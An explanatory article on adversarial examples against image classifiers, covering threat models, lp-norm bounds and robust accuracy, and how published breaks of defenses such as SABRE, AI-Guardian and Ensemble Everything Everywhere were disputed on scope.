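# How breaks of adversarial defenses are disputed through their threat models

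## What a robustness claim states and what counts as breaking it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine learning model err. In the most familiar cases, the attacker changes an image so slightly that people still see the same thing in it, but a model that labelled the original correctly gives the changed copy a different label. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and most have since been broken. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) counts more than 30 published defenses that he has broken.

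A defender can dispute a break by arguing that the attack did something they never claimed the defense would withstand. Whether that argument is fair depends on the defense's threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions under which the defense is supposed to hold.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. It read 99.2% of the evaluation images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the model's answer worse, then moves every pixel by the same amount in that direction. A change of 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), leaves a digit readable to a person, but it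 reduced the network's accuracy to 6.4%.

The same team also trained a network on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training. It classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran, projected gradient descent. This attack takes many small steps of the same sort and moves the image back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. The 89.3% figure is a robustness claim, and it means little without its conditions, which are that no pixel changes by more than 0.3 and that the attacker knows the network completely.

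### The threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They think a defense needs one even when its purpose has nothing to do with security, since otherwise no experiment could properly contradict it. An attacker with no limits could replace the image or flip bits in the model's weights, and every defense would fail trivially. If the defender leaves the limits vague, they can claim after any failure that the attack was outside them.

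The current reference for the vocabulary is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which they occur. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer the broader definition at the head of this section, which does not require the attacker to modify an existing input. An image that an attacker draws from scratch counts under the broader definition but arguably not under NIST's.

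The main distinction among attack goals is between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. Every successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one, so a claim to withstand untargeted attacks is stronger. Some applications need less than either kind of robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

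On knowledge, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its architecture, its training data and whatever defense it contains.
- Black-box attackers know little or nothing of the inside, but can usually send the model inputs and look at its answers, which may be confidence scores or only the final label.
- Gray-box attackers fall in between, for instance because they know the architecture and not the weights.

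Hiding a model protects it less than one might expect, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports attacks on seven defenses, states that any convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

Most disputes are about what the attacker is permitted to do. Gilmer and colleagues sort the permitted actions into five kinds, from changes nobody could notice to no constraint at all. In nearly every defense paper they surveyed, though, the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε in a chosen norm.

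### Measuring the change

Call the original image x and the attacker's change δ, so that the attacked image is x + δ. For an MNIST image δ is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel. The lp norm of a list of n numbers is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry dominates, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The L0 "norm" (not a true norm) counts the pixels that changed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for L0, L2 and L∞ because earlier work had used those three. They declined to say which was best, since none of them matches human perception.

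The norms can disagree completely about which of two changes is larger:

| Change to a 784-pixel image | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235.2 | 784 |
| One pixel moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The 8.4 is the square root of 784 × 0.3², or 28 × 0.3. The signs of the changes don't affect it, so the attacker can brighten dark pixels and darken light ones.) A defender who declares an L∞ bound of 0.3 claims to withstand the faint change to the whole image but makes no claim about the single flipped pixel. An L2 bound of 1.5 covers the flipped pixel but not the faint change, which is more than five times too large.

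The number ε is the largest change the threat model allows, and the lp-ball around x is the set of all images within ε of x. The value of ε depends on the scale used for brightness. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues give the bound as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defenses, gives the same bound as 8/255, or about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1.

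ε also has a sensible upper limit. Carlini explains that at an L∞ bound of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is about 10% on ten classes. The defense he was examining had reported over 60% accuracy at that bound, which showed, without any attack, that something had gone wrong in the evaluation.

### One image and the whole test set

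Write f(x) for the label the model gives to x, and y for the true label. The pointwise claim, about a single image, is then:

for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) = y

Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which this claim is true. The claim is false for an image if even one permitted δ fools the model.

Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because δ = 0 is always permitted and an image the model already gets wrong counts as a failure. The accuracy figures for the defense Carlini examined also violated this limit, at 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. The attack in the paper was therefore less effective than leaving the images unchanged.

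Nobody can try every δ, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers nearly always report the share of images the network still classified correctly under the attacks they ran, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A more thorough search can lower this bound without any change to the network. The adversarially trained MNIST network scored 93.2% against projected gradient descent with 40 steps from one starting point, 90.4% with 20 starting points, and 89.3% with 20 starting points and 100 steps. Certified defenses prove the pointwise claim for particular images, so the share of images with a proof is a lower bound, often far below the true robust accuracy.

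The two claims fail in different ways. The pointwise claim covers every δ in the ball, so one counterexample refutes it. For a certified defense, a genuine counterexample would mean an error in the proof or in the code.

An accuracy claim is harder to overturn because it allows for some failures. On the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, a robust accuracy of 89.3% allows for 1,070 images on which some attack succeeds, so an attacker has to push the total above 1,070 to refute the claim. Failures from different attacks count toward this total, since an image is lost if any attack fools it. An attack that fools only 5% of images can therefore lower robust accuracy by five percentage points if all earlier attacks failed on those images. AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench, combines four attacks this way, running each only on the images that the previous ones failed to fool.

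A break, in the useful sense, shows that a defense is much less robust than its authors claimed. How many extra failures that takes is partly a matter of judgement. The top CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues show has a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% once its developers' own, slightly stronger evaluation is counted, a difference of two images in ten thousand. This strictly refutes the higher figure, but it would be silly to call it a break. When Carlini changed one line of a defense's evaluation code and its accuracy fell to 0%, that was clearly a break.

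### Five conditions for an in-scope break

For a successful attack to count against the claim the defender actually made, it has to meet five conditions:

1. The change is within the declared size.
2. The change is of the declared kind.
3. The true label is the same after the change as before it.
4. The attacker had only the knowledge and access that the threat model permits.
5. The system under attack is the one the defender described.

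Each disputed break in the literature turns on the denial of one of these.

Carlini and colleagues, several of whom have broken defenses themselves, hold that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the size and kind of change the defense claims to resist. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of at most 1.5, they write, an attack must stay below 1.5 in L2. Adversarial examples with an L∞ norm below 0.1 would not break the defense, though they would be useful research because they might show that it has little practical value.

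An attack is in scope for a norm-bounded claim if its final δ is within the bound, whichever norm the attacker had in mind. On a 784-pixel image, a change of at most 0.05 per pixel has an L2 norm of at most 1.4, so it always falls inside an L2 bound of 1.5. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the L2 norm can be as high as 2.8, so someone has to measure it. The same test applies to changes that nobody would call noise. A shifted image can also be written as x + δ, and would be in scope if δ were small enough. It rarely is, because, as Gilmer and colleagues observe, moving a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any lp norm for most images. For a norm-bounded claim, then, the size and kind of a change are judged by the same measurement. They are still worth separating because a defender who objects that the attacker changed too much starts an argument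 about ε, while one who objects that the attacker changed the wrong thing starts an argument about the norm.

The formula requires the answer y everywhere in the ball, which makes sense only if y is the right answer throughout. This condition is easy to miss because the formula leaves it out. Researchers try to choose an ε that meets it, but they do not always succeed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for permitted changes that alter what people see. They pushed each MNIST image towards a digit of another class, then asked people to label the results, counting a success when more than 70% agreed on a new label. At an L∞ bound of 0.3, their automated method succeeded on 21% of images. At 0.4, it succeeded on 37%, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88%.

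They then tried these images on a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was correct, since the model kept its answer across the whole ball as its makers had proved, but in some places that answer was no longer right. The reverse case causes trouble for attackers. If a permitted change turns a 3 into a 5 and the model answers 5, the answer is an error under the formula, but a person would consider it correct, and a defender can reasonably refuse to count the error.

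An attack meets the condition on knowledge and access if it uses no more than the threat model allows. A black-box attack that succeeds against a white-box claim is therefore in scope, while a white-box attack on a defense that promised only black-box robustness is not. Many defenders cannot object that an attacker had too much access, because the pointwise claim does not refer to an attacker. That claim is false if a bad δ exists in the ball, whether someone found it with full access to the weights or by a lucky guess. The knowledge condition matters when the claim is about what an attacker can find, or when the model depends on something secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. In the second case, Carlini and colleagues accept that the drawn values stay hidden, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

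The condition on the system protects defenders from attacks on something they did not propose, such as a faulty release of their code. Carlini accepts this. After his one-line break, the authors replied that the released code was incomplete, and he did not object to their correcting it. He did object that the new version contained a component absent from the paper. He argued that if the defense works without that component, the first attack should have failed, and if it needs the component, the paper should have described it.

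## Breaks that use a larger perturbation than declared

If a defender claims robustness at ε = 0.3 and an attacker fools the model with a change of 0.4, the claim still stands because it covered only changes up to 0.3. A defender's objection that the change was too large is the easiest to check, because anyone who has both images can subtract one from the other and find the largest difference.

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, classifies an image by combining predictions from a network's intermediate layers at several resolutions. Four researchers attacked it and reported that its accuracy fell almost to zero under the usual L∞ bound of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the result to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds,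 and in each round the code limited the change to 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of from the original, so the total perturbation grew by about 8/255 a round. Fort measured 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and the full 20 could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected the bug and added results from a second team testing the same defense. Fort was right about the first attack, but attacks within the bound still broke the defense, reducing accuracy from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes) and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense and says the first attack targeted a quick demonstration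 version, so his figure and the 14% may well describe different models.

### How sharp the edge can be

The reply is sound however narrowly the attack misses the bound, and a model can fail very soon after it. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, expected the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues to do badly against changes larger than the 0.3 used in its training. To see whether they could fix this, they retrained it at ten values of ε, from 0.1 to 1.0, and tested each version against the same kind of attack at the same ε. For the five smallest values, they found:

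| ε in training and testing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.38% | 99.00% | 98.16% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Accuracy under attack | 95.53% | 92.65% | 91.14% | 11.35% | 11.35% |

The score drops from 91.14% to 11.35% because training collapsed at ε = 0.4. Each column is a different network, so the drop does not show how the 0.3 network would fare against a slightly stronger attack. The network trained at 0.4 cannot classify digits even without an attack. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a network that always answers "1" scores exactly 11.35%. At ε = 0.7 the score was 10.28%, which is what a network gets by always answering "7".

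The table therefore shows whether this training recipe works at a given ε, and the recipe stops working somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. It does not measure how the network trained at 0.3 performs at 0.4, but Tramèr and colleagues cite the original work of Mądry and colleagues for the finding that such a network has very little robustness there. This isn't surprising, since the training does not optimize for robustness to perturbations larger than those it uses.

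Sharma and Chen find the collapse understandable because changes above 0.3 are plainly visible. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, because Tramèr and colleagues describe two other MNIST defenses that hold at 0.4 by the usual measure, one with 60% accuracy under attack and the other with a certified accuracy of 87%. One defense's failure at 0.4 is therefore poor evidence that no defense can hold there.

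### Why evaluators still test beyond ε

Any change an attacker may make at ε = 0.3 is also permitted at 0.4. Robust accuracy therefore cannot rise as ε grows, and at a large enough ε it must fall to chance. If measured accuracy rises with ε, or levels off well above chance, the attack is missing adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise defenders to plot accuracy against increasing ε until the attack succeeds on every image.

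An L∞ perturbation of ε = 0.5 can turn every test image into the uniform grey image from the previous section, because no pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The model then gives the same answer for every image, and that answer is right for only one class. With ten equally common classes, the accuracy curve must therefore fall to 10% or lower by ε = 0.5.

At a perturbation of 0.5, the highest accuracy any classifier can guarantee on the MNIST test set is 11.35%, the share of ones, the most common digit. The collapsed networks in Sharma and Chen's table reached that limit. The limit does not apply at 0.4, so it does not explain their low accuracy there.

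Grey works for all images at once, but the argument applies to any pair. If two images with different labels differ by at most 2ε at every pixel, their average lies within ε of both. The model can give the average only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, and can therefore reduce the accuracy of any model that ever gives two different answers to 0%.

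In 2024, Carlini applied these limits to two defenses from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences. The newer defense, SABRE, filters noise out of an image before a network classifies it. Carlini overturned its evaluation by changing a single line of code. The SABRE paper plots accuracy on MNIST up to ε = 0.5. Carlini's blog post gives the accuracy at that bound as over 60%, while *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives about 92.66%, an estimate that GPT-4 made from the published SABRE paper and that Carlini says he checked. Both values are several times the ceiling.

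SABRE's reply was that the limit was theoretically sound but did not guarantee that any attack would find such perturbations. This is a fair description of the measurements, since the attacks tested did not find the grey square. But it gives up the claim of robust accuracy, which depends on the perturbations that exist and not only on those an attack finds, and an attacker can produce a grey square without looking at the model.

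They also explained why accuracy on one dataset was higher under attack than without it. They said the filter removes noise from both clean and attacked inputs, and filters more strongly when there is more noise. Carlini replies that, even so, leaving the inputs unchanged would have been a stronger attack.

The fault turned out to be in how the evaluation computed gradients, the directions in which an attack like projected gradient descent moves each pixel. The code treated the filter as if it passed images through unchanged, an approximation that attackers use when a component has no usable gradient of its own. SABRE's filter did have one, and the approximation threw it away. With the approximation removed, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5% at ε = 0.3, and to 0% when Carlini raised the number of attack steps from 7 to 100. (The authors went on to revise the defense several times.)

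The older defense, AI-Guardian, appeared at the 2023 conference. The AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time at the largest budget it plotted, 2.5 per pixel, although a pixel can change by at most 1. It also reported that an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, called the 15% result exceptionally unlikely but not mathematically impossible, since a model could in principle classify by the border alone. In his 2024 post he called it impossible. The earlier wording is more accurate, although most MNIST digits lie entirely within the central area, so a model that used only the border would hardly be recognizing digits.

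AI-Guardian depends on keeping secret both the pattern it stamps on each image and the way it shuffles the labels. Carlini recovered the pattern by querying the defended model, and worked out the shuffling from the unprotected base model, whose gradients the threat model lets an attacker compute. He then reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% with changes of at most 0.25, a bound its authors had considered.

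SABRE and AI-Guardian could not have dismissed the impossible points as out of scope, because both papers had plotted those points themselves. Even when an evaluator runs the large-ε test on their own initiative, calling the result out of scope misses the test's purpose, which is to check whether the attack code works. Carlini never suggested that a successful attack at 0.5 would refute a claim about 0.3. But if the attack fails at 0.5, the code doesn't work on this model, and the same code produced the figure at 0.3. The defender then has no evidence for the claim, though it could still be true. For both SABRE and AI-Guardian, it took an attack inside the bound to show that the claim was false.

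Accuracy that rises with the allowed perturbation still turns up in careful work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on models that read marks on voting ballots. For one of them, VGG-16, accuracy under attack was 0 at ε = 64/255 and 0.453 at 255/255. The true value at 255/255 must also be 0, since the changes that worked at 64/255 are still allowed. Nobody was defending the model and the rise did no harm here, but a plot of only the 255/255 result would have made the model look fairly robust.

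A curve with the right shape doesn't prove much, because an attack could miss half of the adversarial examples at a perturbation of 0.3 and still find enough by 0.5 to reduce accuracy to chance. Carlini and colleagues say that passing their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

The first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere was uninformative because its perturbation limit was too large. After 20 rounds the limit was 160/255, or about 0.63, which is more than enough to turn any image into a grey square. One would expect any classifier, good or bad, to have near-zero accuracy at that limit.

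### Reporting the smallest successful change

An attacker can avoid the argument about which ε to test by not fixing one. Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and such an attack, if allowed to run without a limit, should succeed on every image. The success rate then carries no information, and the useful result is the size of the change. For one image it is

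d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

and attackers usually report the mean or median of d(x) over the test images.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attacked defensive distillation, a training method that made existing attacks fail by inflating the numbers from which a network computes its final probabilities. After compensating for the inflation, they made a defended MNIST network give the label they had chosen on 96.4% of images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of 784.

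The result doesn't settle whether 37 pixels is too many to change. Carlini and Wagner could avoid that question because they found that the defended network resisted targeted attacks no better than an undefended one, so the defense failed whatever the limit on changed pixels. If attacks on the defended network had needed to change twice as many pixels, its designers could have called that a success, and a critic could have said that 74 pixels is still a small part of the picture.

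If an attack finds the smallest change d(x) that fools the model on each image x, its results also give the robust accuracy at every ε, which is the share of images with d(x) greater than ε. Carlini and colleagues point out that one can sort the images by d(x) and read off the whole curve. The mean of d(x) alone does not show which of two models is more robust at a given ε. Suppose model A is fooled on every image at a change of 0.2, while model B is fooled on half of them at 0.01 and on the other half at 0.39, so that both have a mean of 0.2. At ε = 0.1, model A has a robust accuracy of 100% and model B has 50%. At ε = 0.3, model A has 0% and model B still has 50%.

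An average distortion also leaves the two sides without a standard for settling disagreements. Sharma and Chen's own attack on the MNIST network keeps the total change small but lets single pixels change a lot, and its average L∞ distortion was 0.8 or more. They argued that its images look less distorted than those from an L∞ attack of similar size. That may be true, but a defender who had declared no bound could just as easily call 0.8 out of a possible 1 absurd.

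A declared ε prevents this particular argument, which is a good reason to prefer it when the aim is to decide whether a defense works. The judgement is instead made earlier, when the defender picks ε, and the defender can pick badly. If ε is too small, the claim is true but not very interesting, and if it is too large, no good classifier should satisfy the claim.

### When the label changes inside the ball

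Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image people would classify differently. A robustness claim at ε makes sense for x only if ε is smaller than ε*(x).

Their MNIST experiment, some of whose results appeared in the previous section, tried to measure how often the usual bounds exceed ε*(x). For each of 100 test images, the automated method searched for the closest image from another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. Every evaluator agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified images, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling does not explain the new labels on the modified images.

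At ε = 0.3, the standard bound for MNIST, the automated method changed the label people gave to 21% of images, and the handmade changes did so for 26%. The formula for robust accuracy counts an image as an error if the classifier's answer changes anywhere in the ball, so a classifier that agreed with people on every image would lose the 21% and could score at most about 79%. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3%. The 79% is uncertain by several points because it is based on 100 images, but the gap is large enough to show that some of the network's measured robustness comes from keeping a digit's original label when people would no longer give it that label.

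At 0.4 the gap is much wider. The automated changes put the ceiling for a human-like classifier at about 63%, and the handmade ones at about 12%, against a certified accuracy of 87% for the model that Tramèr and colleagues tested. That model kept the original test label on 96% of the automated images and agreed with the people on 63% of them. (The 60% in the previous section comes from the paper's introduction; 63% is the figure in its results.)

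Tramèr and colleagues refuted the assumption that made the certificate useful, namely that changes of 0.4 don't alter a digit's identity. They call this a break of the certified defense, but it isn't an in-scope break because the certificate held. They are strict about scope elsewhere. When they tested a model on images beyond its declared bound, they marked the result and told readers not to treat it as an attack.

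A smaller ε only partly fixes the problem. Among networks trained at a range of bounds up to 0.4, those trained at larger bounds matched human labels less often on the altered digits, and even those trained below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. On the images whose label had changed at 0.3, the undefended network matched the human label 33% of the time and the network trained at 0.3 never did.

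Finding the right ε also faces a theoretical obstacle. If a distance measure placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label, looking up the nearest labelled example would classify new images perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues use this to prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. A single ε under any ordinary norm is therefore likely to be too small for some images and too large for others.

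MNIST might be a special case, because its bounds are so large. On CIFAR-10 the standard bound is 8/255, about a tenth of MNIST's, and most researchers have assumed that it never changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best result at the time, and collected the 2,629 attacked test images it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

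By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed nothing clear. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. The team had separately extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with computation and data, and found that it also levels off near 90%. The agreement is suggestive, though both numbers are rough.

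The study had only three labellers, all from the team that ran it. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels across, so people misread some of them even without an attack. The labellers' accuracy was on average 25% lower on attacked images than on the unattacked versions, which suggests that the attack caused most of the difficulty. The proportion of invalid images probably also depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more than attacks on ordinary ones, presumably because a robust network's prediction changes only when something in the picture really changes.

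The objection that the label changed holds for 28% of this network's failures, but not for the other 1,902 images. Correcting for those label changes matters on a benchmark where leading entries differ by a point or two, but it does not explain a defense's accuracy falling from 90% to 0%.

Fort makes a version of this reply for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. He reports that when attacks within 8/255 fooled his stronger model, the changes "not infrequently" affected people in the same way. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience a house that the model had classified as a road and a sea that it had classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes to choose from, most people agreed with the model. This fits what Bartoldson and colleagues found, but Fort chose the two images and limited the possible answers, and he gives no count of how often this happens. We therefore can't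 yet tell from his evidence how much of the defense's lost accuracy is due to attacks that changed an image's correct label.

The reply that people can see the change is a different and weaker one. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes trials in which people rarely noticed attacks at small ε but spotted most of those at 8/255, and suggests that attacks of that size may be too noticeable to count as successful. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that changes to its ballot images were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255, so visibility depends a good deal on the images. A norm-bounded claim does not require the change to be invisible. If a change within the declared bound adds visible speckles to a picture of a horse and everyone still calls it a horse, a model that calls it a truck has made an error that counts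 against the claim. Visibility matters when a person watches the inputs, which is the situation the 2025 trials were meant to address, and a defender who relies on that person should say so in the threat model.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the images that AutoAttack can make invalid from the benchmark. This raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. There is a good argument for removal, since an image whose label can change within 8/255 is a bad test for any model. But an attack on one network will find only some of those images, and an attack on the next may find others. Removal also discards valid tests, because many changes within the ball around a removed image leave its label alone, and a model may misclassify those too. Having people label the attacked images would avoid both problems, but every attack would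 need a new human study.

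## Breaks that change the image in a way the norm does not measure

An L∞ bound of 0.3 excludes many changes that would not affect how a person labels an image. An attacker may turn a few pixels from black to white, tilt the picture, or cast a soft shadow over half of it, and some pixels then change by far more than 0.3. If a model fails on such an image, the defender can reply that the threat model does not allow that kind of change.

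That reply is sound if the lp-ball defines the defender's claim, because the defender then promised correct answers only inside it. But the ball may instead stand in for a set that is harder to specify, usually the changes people would not notice. An unnoticeable change that fools the model then counts against the claim even if it lies outside the ball.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) describes how the field came to use the lp ball. An adversarial example was supposed to look similar to the original image, but nobody could define visual similarity precisely, so researchers agreed to count an altered image if and only if its lp distance from the original is small enough. The usual justification is that images close in an lp norm generally look alike. This supports the "if" but not the "only if", because images that look alike can also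 be far apart.

### Changing a few pixels a lot

Mądry's group ran a contest in which anyone could attack its adversarially trained MNIST network, provided no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen thought this rule unrealistic and dropped it. They used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which looks for the image x that minimizes

c·f(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

Here x₀ is the original image, and c and β are weights. f(x) is smallest when the model prefers a wrong label by at least a margin set by the attacker. With β = 0, this is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The L1 term makes the change sparse. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, explain that at each step, the attack restores any pixel whose change is no larger than β and shrinks the other changes by β. Pixels that contribute little therefore keep their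 original values, while the rest can change as much as the attack requires.

Sharma and Chen did not run the attack on the defended network. They made images that fooled three undefended networks of the same design, then tried those images on the defended one. Their untargeted results on 1,000 test images include:

| Attack | Success | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
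| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, margin 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| EAD, margin 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| EAD, margin 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |

All of these changes are far outside the contest's L∞ limit. Yet that limit permits moving every pixel by 0.3, which is about four times as large in L1 as EAD's average change at margin 50, and larger in L2 too. If the L∞ ball was meant to represent small changes in general, it includes some large changes and leaves out these.

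The evidence that the changes look small is weaker than the success rate suggests. To show how subtle EAD can be, Sharma and Chen print images made at a margin of 10, where the attack succeeded 39.9% of the time. Reaching 99.6% took three times as much total change. Their case against the ball as a stand-in also depends on their own judgment of how the images look. The L1 term explains little of the untargeted success, since the L2 attack did almost as well without it. It mattered more for targeted attacks, where EAD succeeded on 98.5% of images and the L2 attack on 92.9%.

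Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, showed why this kind of network fails so easily outside its ball. They trained one in the same way and found that its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold of about ε. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot raise them above the threshold, but one who changes a few pixels by more than that easily can.

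Tramèr and Boneh fooled this network with much smaller changes than Sharma and Chen had used, presumably because they attacked it directly. Its accuracy fell to 11.3% under L2 changes of at most 2. When the attacker could choose for each image between an L∞ change of 0.3, an L2 change of 2 and an L1 change of 10, accuracy was 6.8%. An L1 change of 10 is equivalent to turning ten pixels from black to white.

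The threshold also misleads evaluators. Below it, a small change to a black pixel doesn't affect the filter's output, so the gradient is zero and gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks have no direction to follow. The network's accuracy was high under these attacks, and the low figures came from attacks that use only the model's decisions. Someone testing whether the L∞ ball was a good stand-in with only gradient-based attacks could therefore have wrongly concluded that robustness had carried over to the other norms.

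Lu and colleagues used EAD against MagNet, a defense built on autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress an image and rebuild it. MagNet rejects images that look too unlike its training data and passes rebuilt versions of the rest to the classifier. The attacker did not know about MagNet and designed images to fool the unprotected classifier. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack got past MagNet on at most 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images, while EAD did so on 90% and 80%.

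The objection that EAD changed the image in the wrong way would be weaker here than in the MNIST contest. According to Lu and colleagues, the case for MagNet was that it had stopped a series of known attacks by an attacker unaware of the defense. EAD required no more knowledge than those attacks did, and a list of attacks doesn't define which changes to an image are allowed. Carlini and Wagner had already broken MagNet, but their attacker knew that the defense used an autoencoder.

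A defender could more reasonably object that Lu and colleagues attacked a different system. They trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the published results with the published settings. Their MNIST copy stopped 90% of the L2 attacks, so it was at least working, but their CIFAR-10 copy already let half of them through.

The size of the MNIST changes is also in doubt. For the setting with 90.2% success, Lu and colleagues report a mean L1 norm of 0.433 and a mean L2 norm of 2.803. The L1 norm of a change is never smaller than its L2 norm, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

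### Rotations and shifts

When a white stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels along its left edge turn black and 20 pixels just beyond its right edge turn white. The L∞ norm of the change is 1, the L2 norm is 6.3, and the L1 and L0 norms are both 40. The L∞, L2 and L1 norms are three to four times the bounds that Tramèr and Boneh used for MNIST, which were 0.3, 2 and 10 respectively.

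An lp norm compares each pixel with the one that was in the same place before, so it doesn't track where a stroke has moved. A shift is small in an lp norm only if neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value, as in a photograph of clear sky.

Engstrom and colleagues tested how much rotations and shifts reduce a model's accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on each image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them produced a wrong prediction. This search needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients.

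| Network | No attack | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
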